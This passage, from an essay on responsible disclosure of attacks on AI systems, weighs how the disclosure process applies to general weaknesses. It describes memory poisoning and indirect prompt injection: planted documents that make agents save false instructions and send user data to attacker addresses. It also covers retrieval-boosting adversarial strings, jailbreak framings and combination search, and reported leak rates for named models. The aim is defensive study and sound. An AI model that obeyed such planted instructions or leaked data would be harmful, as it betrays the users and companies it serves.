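# Responsible disclosure of attacks that exploit general features of AI systems

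## How vulnerability disclosure works and what retrieval and memory attacks do

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security weakness privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed or announced time. Researchers and software companies developed it over some thirty years, mostly for product defects, which are weaknesses in one product's design, code or settings that its vendor can correct. Some attacks on AI systems instead exploit a feature that many products share, such as searching documents by meaning or keeping notes between conversations, so one company's correction leaves the other products exposed. A researcher who finds such a general weakness still has to decide whom to tell, when to publish and how much to describe, but the established procedure for those decisions was developed mostly for product defects.

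### The dispute over full disclosure

Until the early 1990s, details of security holes circulated mainly on closed mailing lists of specialists and in academic papers. Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in 1993, let anyone read and discuss them. Its supporters practised full disclosure, releasing all the details to everyone at once, partly to push vendors to fix the holes faster. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats*, trace how hackers of that decade used the practice to establish themselves as employable security experts.

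Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, gave two reasons for distrusting the practice of reporting a flaw only to the vendor. The honest finder may not be the first to know, since attackers sometimes hold an exploit (a working way to use a weakness) for months or years before the vendor hears of it. Exploits also tended to surface between the report and the patch, either through a leak or because somebody else had found the same flaw. Rauch, a founder of the website that maintained Bugtraq, also argued that open discussion had taught programmers to avoid whole classes of mistake, such as the buffer overrun, in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. This argument is the most relevant to general weaknesses, because developers cannot design around a class of error that only a few vendors know about. He wrote that new exploits for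 buffer overruns had once appeared at a rate of ten a week and had since become rare, but he cited no source for either rate. He considered openness compatible with private notice, and Bugtraq encouraged people to tell the vendor before posting.

*It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) gave the vendors' answer. Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, and worms such as Code Red and Nimda had just caused what he estimated as billions of dollars in damage. Each of the five worms he named used holes for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and in some cases the worm's writer had copied the published code down to the file names. The copying is good evidence that publication helped the worm writers, but weaker evidence that silence would have protected anyone else, because Culp also conceded that few people had applied the available patches, some of which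 had existed for as much as a year.

Vendors preferred what they called "responsible disclosure", usually defined as telling only the vendor until a patch came out. In July 2010, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced that name with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The same month, Katie Moussouris wrote in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that "responsible" was too subjective and that arguing over the word was getting in the way of repairs. Finders would still report privately and wait for a tested remedy, but if attackers were already using the weakness, finder and vendor could publish details together before a patch was ready. *The regimes of ethical hacking* (2025), a historical study, identifies three regimes: full disclosure, coordinated disclosure, and bug bounties, under which companies pay for reports.

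### The stages of a case

A finder who does not want to deal with every vendor alone can go to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes a report to several affected parties. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has done this work since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*. In a shorter companion, CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, it divides a case into six phases:

1. Discovery. A finder identifies the weakness and gathers enough evidence to show it to others.
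2. Reporting. The finder, or someone acting for the finder, sends a private report to the vendor or to a coordinator.
3. Validation and prioritization, which security staff often call triage. The recipient checks that the problem is real and ranks it against other work.
4. Remediation. The vendor prepares and tests a patch, or a workaround where it has no patch. The reporter may confirm that the remedy works.
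5. Public awareness. One or more of the parties publish an advisory that describes the weakness and the remedy.
6. Deployment. The people and organisations that run the product apply the remedy.

The embargo is the time between private notice and publication. Much of that time goes to testing. Moussouris noted that a failure in even 1% of tests could affect millions of Microsoft's customers, and that checking whether an update worked with everything else on their machines often took longer than checking whether it fixed the vulnerability. CERT/CC warns that the risk of a leak rises with the number of parties and the length of the embargo. Evidence of real attacks is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

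During disclosure, the weakness normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public catalogue number that lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same problem. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The catalogue therefore lists occurrences of a weakness in particular products, and each record must identify at least one such product.

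### What the procedure takes for granted

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone is responsible for fixing the flaw, that a discrete fix exists, that the flaw stays secret during the embargo, and that users can install the fix.

The roles in disclosure require an owner, since a private report needs a recipient with the power to act on it. The assumption of a fix is a little less clear. The CVE Program tells its numbering authorities to assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, and it uses the phrase "independently fixable" to decide how many vulnerabilities there are, not whether one exists. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, one of the bodies that assign identifiers, applies a stricter test. Under its checklist, an issue qualifies only if a change in the affected product itself can address it. Moussouris also saw getting updates to customers as the purpose of disclosure, because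 in her view the vast majority of them "will only be protected with an update".

The assumptions that flaws stay secret and that users install patches were shaky from the start. Rauch complained that secrets got out, and the worms Culp described spread through machines whose owners had not applied an available patch. The procedure has therefore never needed all four assumptions to hold perfectly, only well enough that waiting prevents more harm than it causes. This is much harder to show for an attack on features that many AI systems share.

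### Retrieval and memory

An AI assistant combines a language model, which produces text in response to text, with software that assembles the model's input. The model cannot see a company's files on its own. Semantic retrieval supplies them, by finding stored text through closeness of meaning. A separate model converts each stored passage into a long list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and computes for each passage

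similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q and d are the lists for the question and the passage, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions. The term q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |d| are the arrows' lengths. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The software then copies the highest-scoring passages into the model's input. It can therefore match the question "When do invoices go out?" to the sentence "Billing runs on the last Friday of the month", although the two share no important words.

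The score measures only relevance, so a passage written by an attacker can score as high as a legitimate one on the same subject. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) uses an average of the same cosine to estimate how readily a planted entry will be retrieved for the requests an attacker expects.

An AI agent is an assistant that can also take actions, such as sending email. Its persistent memory is information that it saves in one session and reads in later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes this memory as a store with two functions: one writes to the store from the text of the current session, and the other takes a query and returns some of the saved entries. The entries may be facts about the user, records of past tasks, or procedures for the agent to follow in similar tasks.

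Text can get into the memory store in four ways. It can contain an outright request to save something. The developer can give the model standing instructions to keep whatever seems relevant. The software can condense a long session into a summary when space runs out or the session ends. Or the agent can turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases, the model's judgement shapes what the agent keeps. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where an entry came from, so a sentence from a stranger's web page can end up with the same standing as one from the user.

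This design allows two kinds of attack. Indirect prompt injection places instructions in material an AI system will read, so that the system follows them. It works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved documents as one continuous sequence, with no structural boundary between instructions and information. The hostile text must be in that sequence each time for the attack to work. Memory poisoning causes an agent to save false or hostile content that affects its later behaviour. One successful write is enough, and the text need not contain a command, since a false statement about how the company does things may satisfy an instruction to save relevant facts. Defences that scan for explicit commands therefore miss some poisoning attacks, as Dash and colleagues found when they tried existing injection defences against poisoning.

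### An invented case

This example and its figures are invented. A research team tests ten workplace assistants built on language models from four vendors. All ten can search a shared company knowledge base and have persistent memory. The team puts a document in the knowledge base that causes seven of the assistants to save a false standing instruction. One of the seven also sends data to outside addresses without asking the user. The team has a poisoned corpus, a collection of 600 test documents that each contain a payload, the exact text that carries an attack. No one outside the team knows about the test results or the corpus yet.

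Someone who can add files to the knowledge base plants the document, which looks like an ordinary note on office procedure. Days later, an employee asks an assistant a question on the same subject. The search returns the note among the closest matches, and its text is added to the model's input with the question. The employee gets a sensible answer, but the assistant also has a standing policy of saving useful information about how the company works, so it stores the note's false instruction as company practice.

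After that session ends, the attack would survive even if an administrator deleted the planted document, because the saved entry no longer depends on it. In a later session, the employee asks for help with a routine task. The assistant searches its memory, finds the entry and follows it. Neither the employee's request nor any document the assistant has just read contains anything hostile, and the attacker has done nothing since planting the file.

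Real agents have shown the same sequence. In an example from Torres and colleagues, an agent reads an email saying that one of the user's colleagues has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Planted memories of this general kind took effect about 60% of the time on average in their tests. Dash and colleagues point to reported incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, so the problem is hard to attribute to one careless vendor.

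### Where the assumptions give way

In the invented case, responsibility is split among too many parties. The company controls who can add documents. Each assistant's developer controls what goes into memory and what comes out. The model vendors are responsible for models that do not reliably separate instructions from information. Dash and colleagues trace memory poisoning to nine vulnerabilities: two in the model, two in the wording of the developer's instructions and five in the design of the surrounding system. By that count, much of the repair work falls to the assistants' developers, and the model vendors cannot do it for them. A fix by any one developer would protect only that developer's users.

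When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, the CVE Program calls for a separate identifier for each known vulnerable implementation if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and a single identifier if there isn't. It is still an open question whether there is a secure way to combine these models with documents and memory, so it is unclear which rule applies.

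The assumption that each flaw has a discrete fix holds up least well. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an earlier analysis, *Securing AI*, that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly and reduce performance, so disclosures should stress mitigations. CSET also argued that attacks on these systems were brittle and mattered mostly as warnings, but that view looks less convincing after the 2026 results on memory attacks. Partial remedies are still worth having. Torres and colleagues combined a stricter policy on what an agent saves with a screen on what it retrieves, and they report far fewer successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. Each developer would have to adopt and tune similar defences, and none could then claim to have eliminated the weakness.

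Published papers already describe the mechanism, so an embargo cannot hide the idea that a planted document might poison an assistant's memory. It can still hide which documents work and which seven assistants are affected. Up to eleven organisations would have to keep those details private, if each affected assistant has its own developer and all four model vendors are told. A leak becomes more likely as that number grows.

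Many assistants run on the vendor's own servers, so the vendor can install a fix without asking users to do anything, which is better than the situation Culp described. But Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users of hosted models usually cannot see which version they have, and that a problem cannot be reproduced after the repair. A fix that stops an assistant from saving false instructions also does not remove those it has already saved, so somebody has to search the existing memories for false entries that look like ordinary company practice.

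By contrast, the developer of the assistant that sends data without asking can require the user's approval before anything leaves the company, regardless of how the instruction to send it got into the assistant's memory. That part of the finding has a responsible party and a plausible fix, and all four assumptions hold for it about as well as they do for ordinary software.

### "Flaw" as a wider word

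Some of this misfit has led AI researchers to question the word "vulnerability". Cattell and colleagues propose "flaw", meaning any "unexpected model behavior" outside the purpose and limits the model's designers set. One of their reasons is that many serious problems with AI systems, such as bias against a group of people, don't compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, so they fall outside the security definition. Another is that machine-learning systems routinely make mistakes. A vendor learns almost nothing from one junk email that gets past its spam filter, but an easy method of getting any email past the filter deserves a report. In cases between these two, someone has to judge whether a set of examples is a fair sample or a selection of the worst cases. The remedy may also be unlike a patch, such as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose.

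The proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure process would use an expanded model card, a public document in which the vendor states what a system is for and what its limits are. A reporter submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The vendor accepts or rejects the report, and the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. The proposal also includes automatic checks that a reported problem is real and has not come back, and a way to widen a card's scope when many people use a model for something its makers had not planned.

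The wider word helps less in the invented case than it does for reports of bias or unreliable output, where the security definition doesn't help a reporter. Making an assistant follow a false instruction is a loss of integrity, so the security definition already covers it. The CVE Program also forbids its numbering authorities to use the type of technology, including AI, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier. The obstacle is the number of owners, because Cattell and colleagues tie each flaw to one vendor's card. Their examples of acceptable wording include a statement that a model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. If all four model vendors wrote something similar, the same weakness could fall outside every card, and the appeals panel would have little to base a decision on. The word "unexpected" is also a poor fit for an attack that several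 papers have already described.

Attacks on AI systems are also easy to confuse with software bugs that AI finds. CPO Magazine describes government guidance on disclosure that came out as organisations faced the prospect of attackers using AI tools to discover vulnerabilities at "machine speed". When an AI tool finds a buffer overrun in a web browser, the browser's maker is responsible for the bug and can patch it, and the six phases apply as they would if a person had found it. AI tools strain this process by increasing the number of reports and the speed at which attackers can find the same bugs. Cattell and colleagues also separate attacks on AI from faults in the software around a model, such as the programming libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch. Those faults have had CVE identifiers for years.

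## Telling a general weakness from a product defect

Before contacting anyone, the research team in the invented case has to work out whether it has found a general weakness, a product defect or both. Seven of the ten assistants saved the false instruction, which suggests a general weakness, and one of the seven also sent data out without asking, which suggests a product defect. Either inference could be wrong. For example, products can fail in the same way because they share a faulty component, which its supplier could fix for all of them at once.

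### Three meanings of "emergent"

People often call attacks that combine retrieval and memory "emergent". The word can mean at least three things, and each implies that a different party is responsible for the problem.

In the strict sense, behaviour is emergent when it arises from the interaction of components that each work as they should. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) wrote test cases of this kind for agents with persistent memory. In one, an attacker gets three statements into the memory on separate occasions: that the company runs its software in two places, that the newer one is faster, and that the newer one has a particular address. Each statement looks harmless, but an agent that later retrieves all three may conclude that it should use the new address, which belongs to the attacker.

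Gao and colleagues detect such combinations by deleting records and comparing the agent's answers. If d(i) is the change in the answer after deleting record i, then for two records

interaction = d(i) + d(j) − d(i and j)

Suppose d is 1 when a deletion stops the attack and 0 when it doesn't. If the attack needs both records, deleting either or both stops it, so the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only record i matters, the result is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If either record is enough on its own, the result is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The same arithmetic would work for parts of a product, such as its search function and memory.

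"Emergent" can also describe a consequence of an intended design. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested agents whose memory tool came with a description telling them to save organisational rules and compliance requirements. The malicious document looked like a compliance memo, so an agent that saved it was doing what its developer had asked. A vendor may correctly reply to a report that this behaviour is intended, but that doesn't settle whether the weakness is general, because either a single vendor or a whole industry can intend a bad design.

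The word "general" fits least well for a fault in a shared dependency, a component that many products take from the same supplier. One example is an embedding model, which converts text into the lists of numbers used in semantic retrieval. The supplier is responsible for the fault, so for disclosure it is a product defect, though one that affects many other companies. It looks general from the outside because many products fail at once.

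The invented attack may involve all of these. The seven assistants save useful facts by design, the harm comes from combining search with memory, and some of the assistants may run on the same vendor's model.

### A procedure for classifying the finding

A finder can separate the possibilities in three steps.

1. Repeat the attack across vendors, models and document collections, changing one of these at a time. It is worth trying both an identical document everywhere and a version adapted to each product. If the identical document works only on products with a common supplier, and adapting it doesn't help elsewhere, a shared dependency is the likely cause. An attack that works on most products after adaptation points to a general weakness.
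2. Remove product-specific parts one at a time. These include the vendor's instructions to the model, its rules about what to save, individual tools and any approval step. If the attack still works in a plain agent that has only search, memory and a way to act, no vendor's special feature is responsible for it.
3. Ask whether one vendor's fix would protect anyone else. A fix that automatically reaches many companies' products suggests a shared dependency. A fix that protects only one vendor's users is compatible with both a general weakness and a product defect, so the finder has to go back to the first step and check whether other products were ever exposed.

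Few findings will come out cleanly. The experiments published in 2026 show why, and they also show several ways of getting the wrong answer.

### Repeating the attack

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test of retrieval in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They used 11 standard document collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions for each. For each question, they added one malicious text and checked whether it was among the five closest matches. An ordinary malicious text never was. They then used a search algorithm to choose a short string of words and word fragments to put in front of the text and bring it closer in meaning to the question. With five to ten of these words or fragments, the malicious text was retrieved almost every time on seven of the collections.

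Chang and colleagues also compared eight embedding models, some open and some proprietary, and found all of them highly vulnerable. They call the weakness "universal rather than model-specific". That is a strong claim for the design, because they compared the eight models on only one collection of financial questions and the 11 collections using only one default model, which covers 18 of the 88 possible combinations. Nothing in the results suggests that the other 70 would look very different, but a finder who repeats the word "universal" should say which combinations were tested.

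The attack's success also depended on how closely the legitimate documents matched the query. Chang and colleagues measured this by the similarity score of the fifth-best legitimate document, which the malicious text has to beat to get into the top five. On a medical collection where that score averaged about 0.64, the attack never failed. On a large collection of web passages, the score averaged 0.75 when the attack worked and 0.82 when it failed. The number of documents made no visible difference. The mechanism may therefore be common to all these systems while the success rate varies from one customer's files to the next. A vendor who tests the attack on a knowledge base with close matches for the query could honestly fail to reproduce it.

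The transfer tests show how a general weakness can look like a defect in one supplier's models. A string built for one of Alibaba's Qwen embedding models also worked well on other Qwen models, but a string built for the smallest Qwen model got its text retrieved only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. A finder who had tried only that string would have suspected a fault in Qwen. But strings built for OpenAI's model worked there too, and they transferred fairly well, with an average retrieval rate of 74% across the models tested, so the weakness is not specific to one supplier.

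Changing the document collection can even change which part of an attack fails. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents designed to work together. An attack counted as successful only if a target question brought up both documents and ordinary questions brought them up less than 30% of the time, to keep them hidden. Thornton made nine attempts on each of two collections, 67,941 posts from a security question-and-answer site and 96,561 Wikipedia articles, using the same embedding model for both.

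| Collection | Both documents retrieved | Stayed hidden | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security posts | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Wikipedia articles | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

On the security site, the planted documents blended in but were hard to retrieve together. On Wikipedia they always came up, even for questions unrelated to the attack. Another 25 attempts on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern. The overall scores of one in nine and none in nine are too close to tell apart, and Thornton describes the comparison as exploratory, but it still shows that a single headline rate can mislead. Someone who tested only Wikipedia could report complete success or complete failure, depending on whether the definition of success included staying hidden.

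Retrieval is half of the invented attack, and Leong's experiment covers the other half. It tested 29 endpoints, meaning models as customers reach them online, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each endpoint got ten runs, and four got another 30, for a total of 410. Leong simulated the tools, so no real email left the system. In the first session of each run, the user asked the agent to look up and save compliance rules from a document collection that contained the malicious memo. Two unrelated sessions followed. In the last session, the user asked for a draft of a status email, and Leong counted a leak if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address.

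GPT-5.1 leaked in 10 of 10 runs and GPT-5 in 1 of 10, although both models come from the same vendor and ran in the same test system. Their 95% intervals are 72% to 100% and 2% to 40%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In all, seven endpoints leaked in at least nine of their ten runs, and another eleven leaked less often. These included models from both Google and OpenAI.

Most of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models stopped the attack earlier, by not storing the instruction. Opus 4.5 saved nothing in ten runs and usually declined explicitly. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 saved the attacker's address in a few runs, but always inside a security warning. Sonnet 4.5 stored the address once and leaked once. Leong could not evaluate Opus 5 because a content filter ended each session after the document appeared, before the model could save anything.

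These rates come from one malicious memo, and the user had asked the agent to save whatever rules it found. The invented case is harder for the attacker because nobody asks the assistant to save anything. The setup also guaranteed that the agent would see the memo, so it didn't test retrieval. Gao and colleagues averaged over 1,227 varied cases and found far less difference between models. Without defences, the ten models they tested gave the attacker's intended answer in 55% to 67% of cases. They measured answers, not emails, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but averaging over many cases probably explains some of the narrower range. With a single memo, a model's rate can easily be near 0% or 100%, so a zero is weak evidence that the vendor has solved the problem.

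### Removing one part at a time

Leong also removed tools from an agent to see which ones the attack needed. With all the tools available and a slightly different request, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini both leaked in 50 of 50 runs. In the last session, Leong then removed the tool for reading saved memories. GPT-4.1-mini no longer leaked in any of 95 runs, but GPT-5.1 still leaked in 74 of 99 because it searched the document collection again and found the original memo. When Leong removed the search tool as well, neither model leaked in any run (173 for GPT-4.1-mini and 285 for GPT-5.1).

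GPT-5.1 could therefore reach the same instruction through either memory or search, much like the case above where either record would be enough. A finder who removed only the memory tool might have concluded that memory had little to do with the attack. The size of the reductions is uncertain, because the runs with tools removed were done before a software bug was fixed and in different months from the runs with all tools available. The evidence that GPT-5.1 used search when it lacked the memory tool is stronger, because the logs record a document search in every successful run without that tool.

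These tests used a plain agent that Leong had assembled, with no vendor's finished product around the model. The fact that it leaked is good evidence for a general mechanism. Leong attributes the attack to the "interaction between retrieval, memory persistence, and tool-calling". Leong has withdrawn an earlier claim to have notified the vendors.

A finder can isolate what a finished product contributes by keeping the model the same and changing the software around it. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) did this in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* with OpenClaw and Claude Code, two agents that run on the user's own machine. They ran both agents with the same three models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, and tested them on 360 plain text, image and PDF documents. Each document contained an ordinary quiz question and a hidden request to remember a rule, such as inviting a certain account to every new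 calendar event. The table gives the share of later sessions in which the poisoned memory led to a leak.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 70.0% | 30.8% |

Claude Code leaked more often than OpenClaw with every model, but OpenClaw saved the rule more often, at an average rate of 73.7% compared with 66.9% for Claude Code. The products therefore share a weakness but are most exposed at different stages. In some tasks, the gap in leak rates also widened with use. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and an email task, OpenClaw's leak rate fell from 36.7% to 10.0% after five harmless interactions, while Claude Code's fell only from 93.3% to 86.7%.

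Huang and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Code with other developers' models, while Leong tested Anthropic's models without Claude Code. Neither experiment shows what happens when a customer uses the two together, which is presumably the first thing Anthropic would want to know. A finder has to test that combination to make a claim about it.

Chang and colleagues found a similar effect of the surrounding system. When a single agent built on GPT-4o read a poisoned email, it ran the attacker's program in 2% to 4% of trials. In a system where several agents divided the work, the rate rose to 72% to 80%. The researchers had also adapted the malicious text to the second system, so the change of system may not explain the whole increase. Even so, the low rate was clearly not a fixed property of GPT-4o.

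### When a failed attack means little

Leong's paper is also useful because it documents testing mistakes that made leading models look safer than they were. An early screen of 21 models found no leaks in 210 runs because the malicious document was missing from the collection the agents searched. With the document loaded, three Gemini models that had looked resistant leaked in one, five and ten of ten runs. Later, a bug in the memory tool discarded the attacker's instruction and stored only a label. GPT-5.1 leaked in 0 of 10 runs with the bug and in 10 of 10 without it.

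The wording of the user's request also mattered. When the user asked only for a draft and supplied no content, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 each leaked in none of 40 runs, but they almost never sent any email at all. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the message, GPT-5.4 leaked in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Haiku 4.5 in 6.

Before recording that a product resisted an attack, a finder should check in the logs that the document reached the model, that the memory tool worked, and that the product attempted the kind of action the attack depends on. A run in which the document never arrived should not count as a test of memory. These checks also make comparisons between vendors fairer, because a product with a broken search function would otherwise look safer than one whose search works.

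### Whose fix would help whom

The nine memory vulnerabilities listed by Dash and colleagues range from a product defect to a general weakness of language models. One applies only to HERMES, an agent from Nous Research that turns finished tasks into saved procedures and revises them each time it uses them. If an attacker gets a bad step into a procedure, the revisions can build further steps around it. This is a product defect within a general problem, because Nous Research could change how HERMES revises its procedures, but no other company was exposed in that way and so none would be safer. At the other extreme, language models in general fail to separate instructions from information. A vendor that repaired this in its own model would protect every assistant built on that model, as a supplier does when it fixes a shared dependency, but not assistants built on other models.

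Some fixes do not even carry over between two models from the same vendor. In one of Leong's tests, the developer's instructions told the agent not to act on any email rules found in memory. With this instruction, GPT-5.1 leaked in 0 of 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini leaked in all 50.

Other fixes are available to everyone, but each developer has to install them. Thornton tried hybrid retrieval, which ranks documents by shared keywords as well as by meaning. In 50 attacks on the security posts, ordinary semantic retrieval returned both planted documents 38% of the time, and hybrid retrieval never did. When Thornton designed new attacks to beat both kinds of ranking, both documents came up every time, and between 20% and 44% of the attacks also stayed hidden. Thornton presents this result as a drop from 38%, but the 38% includes attacks that didn't stay hidden. Counting only those that did, the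 original attacks succeeded 6% of the time against ordinary semantic retrieval. Thornton also ran the new attacks on a much smaller sample of documents, so it is hard to tell how much hybrid retrieval protects against an attacker who expects it.

Huang and colleagues tested a safeguard closer to the approval missing from the invented case. They added a reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent to get the user's confirmation before saving rules from outside sources or disclosing information because of a saved rule. In the calendar task, the share of rules saved from hidden text in PDFs fell from 83.3% to 6.7% on Claude Code and from 53.3% to zero on OpenClaw. For rules in plain text, it fell much less, from 96.7% to 84.4% on Claude Code and from 100% to 66.7% on OpenClaw. Once a rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference, and both products still leaked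 information in 96.7% of later sessions.

The model could disregard the reminder. Software can instead hold every outgoing message until the user presses a button, whether or not the model follows instructions. This kind of control is the more promising fix for the assistant that sends data without asking, though Huang and colleagues didn't test it and users can approve a bad message by mistake.

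### Two disclosure tracks for the invented case

In these experiments, poisoning memory through retrieved documents worked on models from several vendors, both in finished products and in a plain test agent, so it is reasonable to treat it as a general weakness. But the results varied widely between models, products and document collections, and some of the differences came from features that a single vendor controls. One finding may therefore need two disclosure tracks, one for the general mechanism and one for the defects that make it worse in particular products.

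For the research team, the first task is to be clear about how much seven out of ten can support. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate an underlying rate from a small number of yes-or-no results, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. The team can say that the attack works on a substantial share of assistants like these, but not that it works on most of them.

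Even that range is probably too narrow. The formula treats the ten assistants as independent draws from a larger population, but the team chose them, and they use models from only four vendors. The team should sort the results by vendor. If the seven assistants that saved the instruction include models from all four, a fault in one vendor's model can't explain the result. If all seven use the same vendor's model, a shared dependency is a serious possibility, and the team should try other models in the same assistants before it calls the weakness general. It should also repeat the attack on a second knowledge base and check that the planted document reached the three assistants that saved nothing. If it never reached two of them, the result is seven out of eight, not seven out of ten.

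The missing confirmation step needs its own test. The team can delete the false memory, remove the planted document, and give that assistant a harmless reason to send a file to an outside address that the team controls. If the assistant still sends the file without asking, the fault does not depend on memory poisoning. The team should run the same test on the other nine assistants. If they ask first, or have no means of sending files, only one developer has this problem, and that developer can fix it. If several of the others also send the file without asking, each of their developers has a similar defect to fix, and the team should report it to each of them.

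On the facts given so far, the confirmation step is a separate product defect. The assistant's developer should get a report specifically on this behaviour, with steps to reproduce it. The saving of false instructions belongs on the other track, with the results for all ten assistants. The team should also keep the two tracks separate in its records, because the developer could add an approval button and truthfully report the defect as fixed while the assistant still saves false instructions.

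## Deciding whether vendors should be told

The research team in the invented case has two findings to consider. The missing confirmation step needs little debate, because it is a product defect with one responsible developer. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) describe an ordinary defect of this sort and consider it obvious that the researchers should tell the manufacturer before they tell the public, whether one judges actions by their results or by the duties people owe each other.

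Deciding what to do about the seven assistants that saved a false instruction is harder. Researchers who publish a general weakness without first telling vendors privately usually argue that the class of attack is already public, that no vendor can fix it, or that no particular vendor is at fault. All three claims are often true, but none of them alone shows that a private report would be useless.

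### "The attack is already public"

A vendor that knows about a class of attack can still learn from a new example. Programmers knew about buffer overruns for years, but the maker of each vulnerable program still had to find out where its own overrun was. This is the weakness in arguing that vendors needn't be told about an attack because published work already describes its class. The rest of the argument is stronger, since anyone can check whether the published work exists, and it is reasonable to assume that a large vendor's security staff have read it.

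Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, relied on this argument after testing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. A model trained to carry out attacks tried to get Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to each fulfil five harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email. It succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times on the first message, and in all four it presented the request as academic or professional work. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the vendors, because these framings were widely known and "no novel technical vulnerability was identified".

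Yet Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers. If the wording would be new to attackers, it may be new to the vendors too. The prompts may still be less useful to vendors, though. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, while a vendor wants to stop the whole class, and training a model to refuse four particular prompts may do little to stop a fifth. The evidence was also thin, with only one conversation for each pairing of model and request, and Owiredu-Ashley warned against treating any result as a stable property of a model. The vendors clearly didn't need to be told that academic framing exists, but they might have wanted the four prompts that had just worked on their models, and Owiredu-Ashley could have asked them in three emails.

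Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, had far more to report. Their software starts from published jailbreak techniques, combines and rewrites them, and keeps whatever works best. It eventually succeeded on every harmful request they tried, across 36 models. That figure needs some caution, because the software stopped as soon as a judging model accepted an answer, so any mistake by the judge counted as a success. They did not notify vendors before submitting the paper, and they gave three reasons:

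- The harmful requests came from public benchmarks, so the vendors already knew about them.
- The techniques came from published work.
- The paper doesn't release the full collection of successful attacks.

The benchmarks contain the requests, not the prompts that got past a model's refusals. A vendor surely knows that people will ask its model for malware, but it may not know which wording will get an answer. The claim about published techniques is true of the starting material, but Alotaibi and Ahmed also report that their software "frequently discovers novel combinations absent from the initial library". They say they intend to notify vendors in future when their results include "previously unreported attack structures", and their own description suggests that this paper's results may already qualify. They could distinguish a new combination of old techniques from a new structure, but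 the distinction would probably not matter to a vendor trying to block the attack.

Keeping the full collection private limits what attackers gain from publication, but has no bearing on whether the collection would be useful to vendors. It also limits attackers less than it might seem to, because Alotaibi and Ahmed released the software, its library of techniques and its starting prompts. In the cases for which they kept query logs, the median search for an attack took 24 queries to the target model. They also recommend using such attacks to train defensive software, which is a good argument for sending the attacks to the people who build it.

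Alotaibi and Ahmed offer to give any affected vendor the attacks on its models, with the details needed to reproduce them. This is much better than offering nothing, but a vendor has to come across the paper, notice its own model among the 36, and write to ask. The models come from fewer than twenty developers, so Alotaibi and Ahmed could have sent the offer to all of them in an afternoon.

Some researchers notify vendors even when the idea behind an attack is already public. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reported its attack to the vendors of all five safety guards it tested, although a blog post had already described an informal version. It was then published without an embargo, since there was little left to keep secret. This seems the right way to treat a public class of attack. Prior publication weakens the case for waiting, but a vendor may not know that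 the attack works on its product until someone reports it.

*GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that help build and test software, made a narrower exception. The researchers sent GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full details of the vulnerabilities they had confirmed, but did not send separate notices for two attacks in a class that others had already reported publicly. That omission is easier to defend because the companies were already dealing with closely related reports from the same team.

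### "No vendor can fix it"

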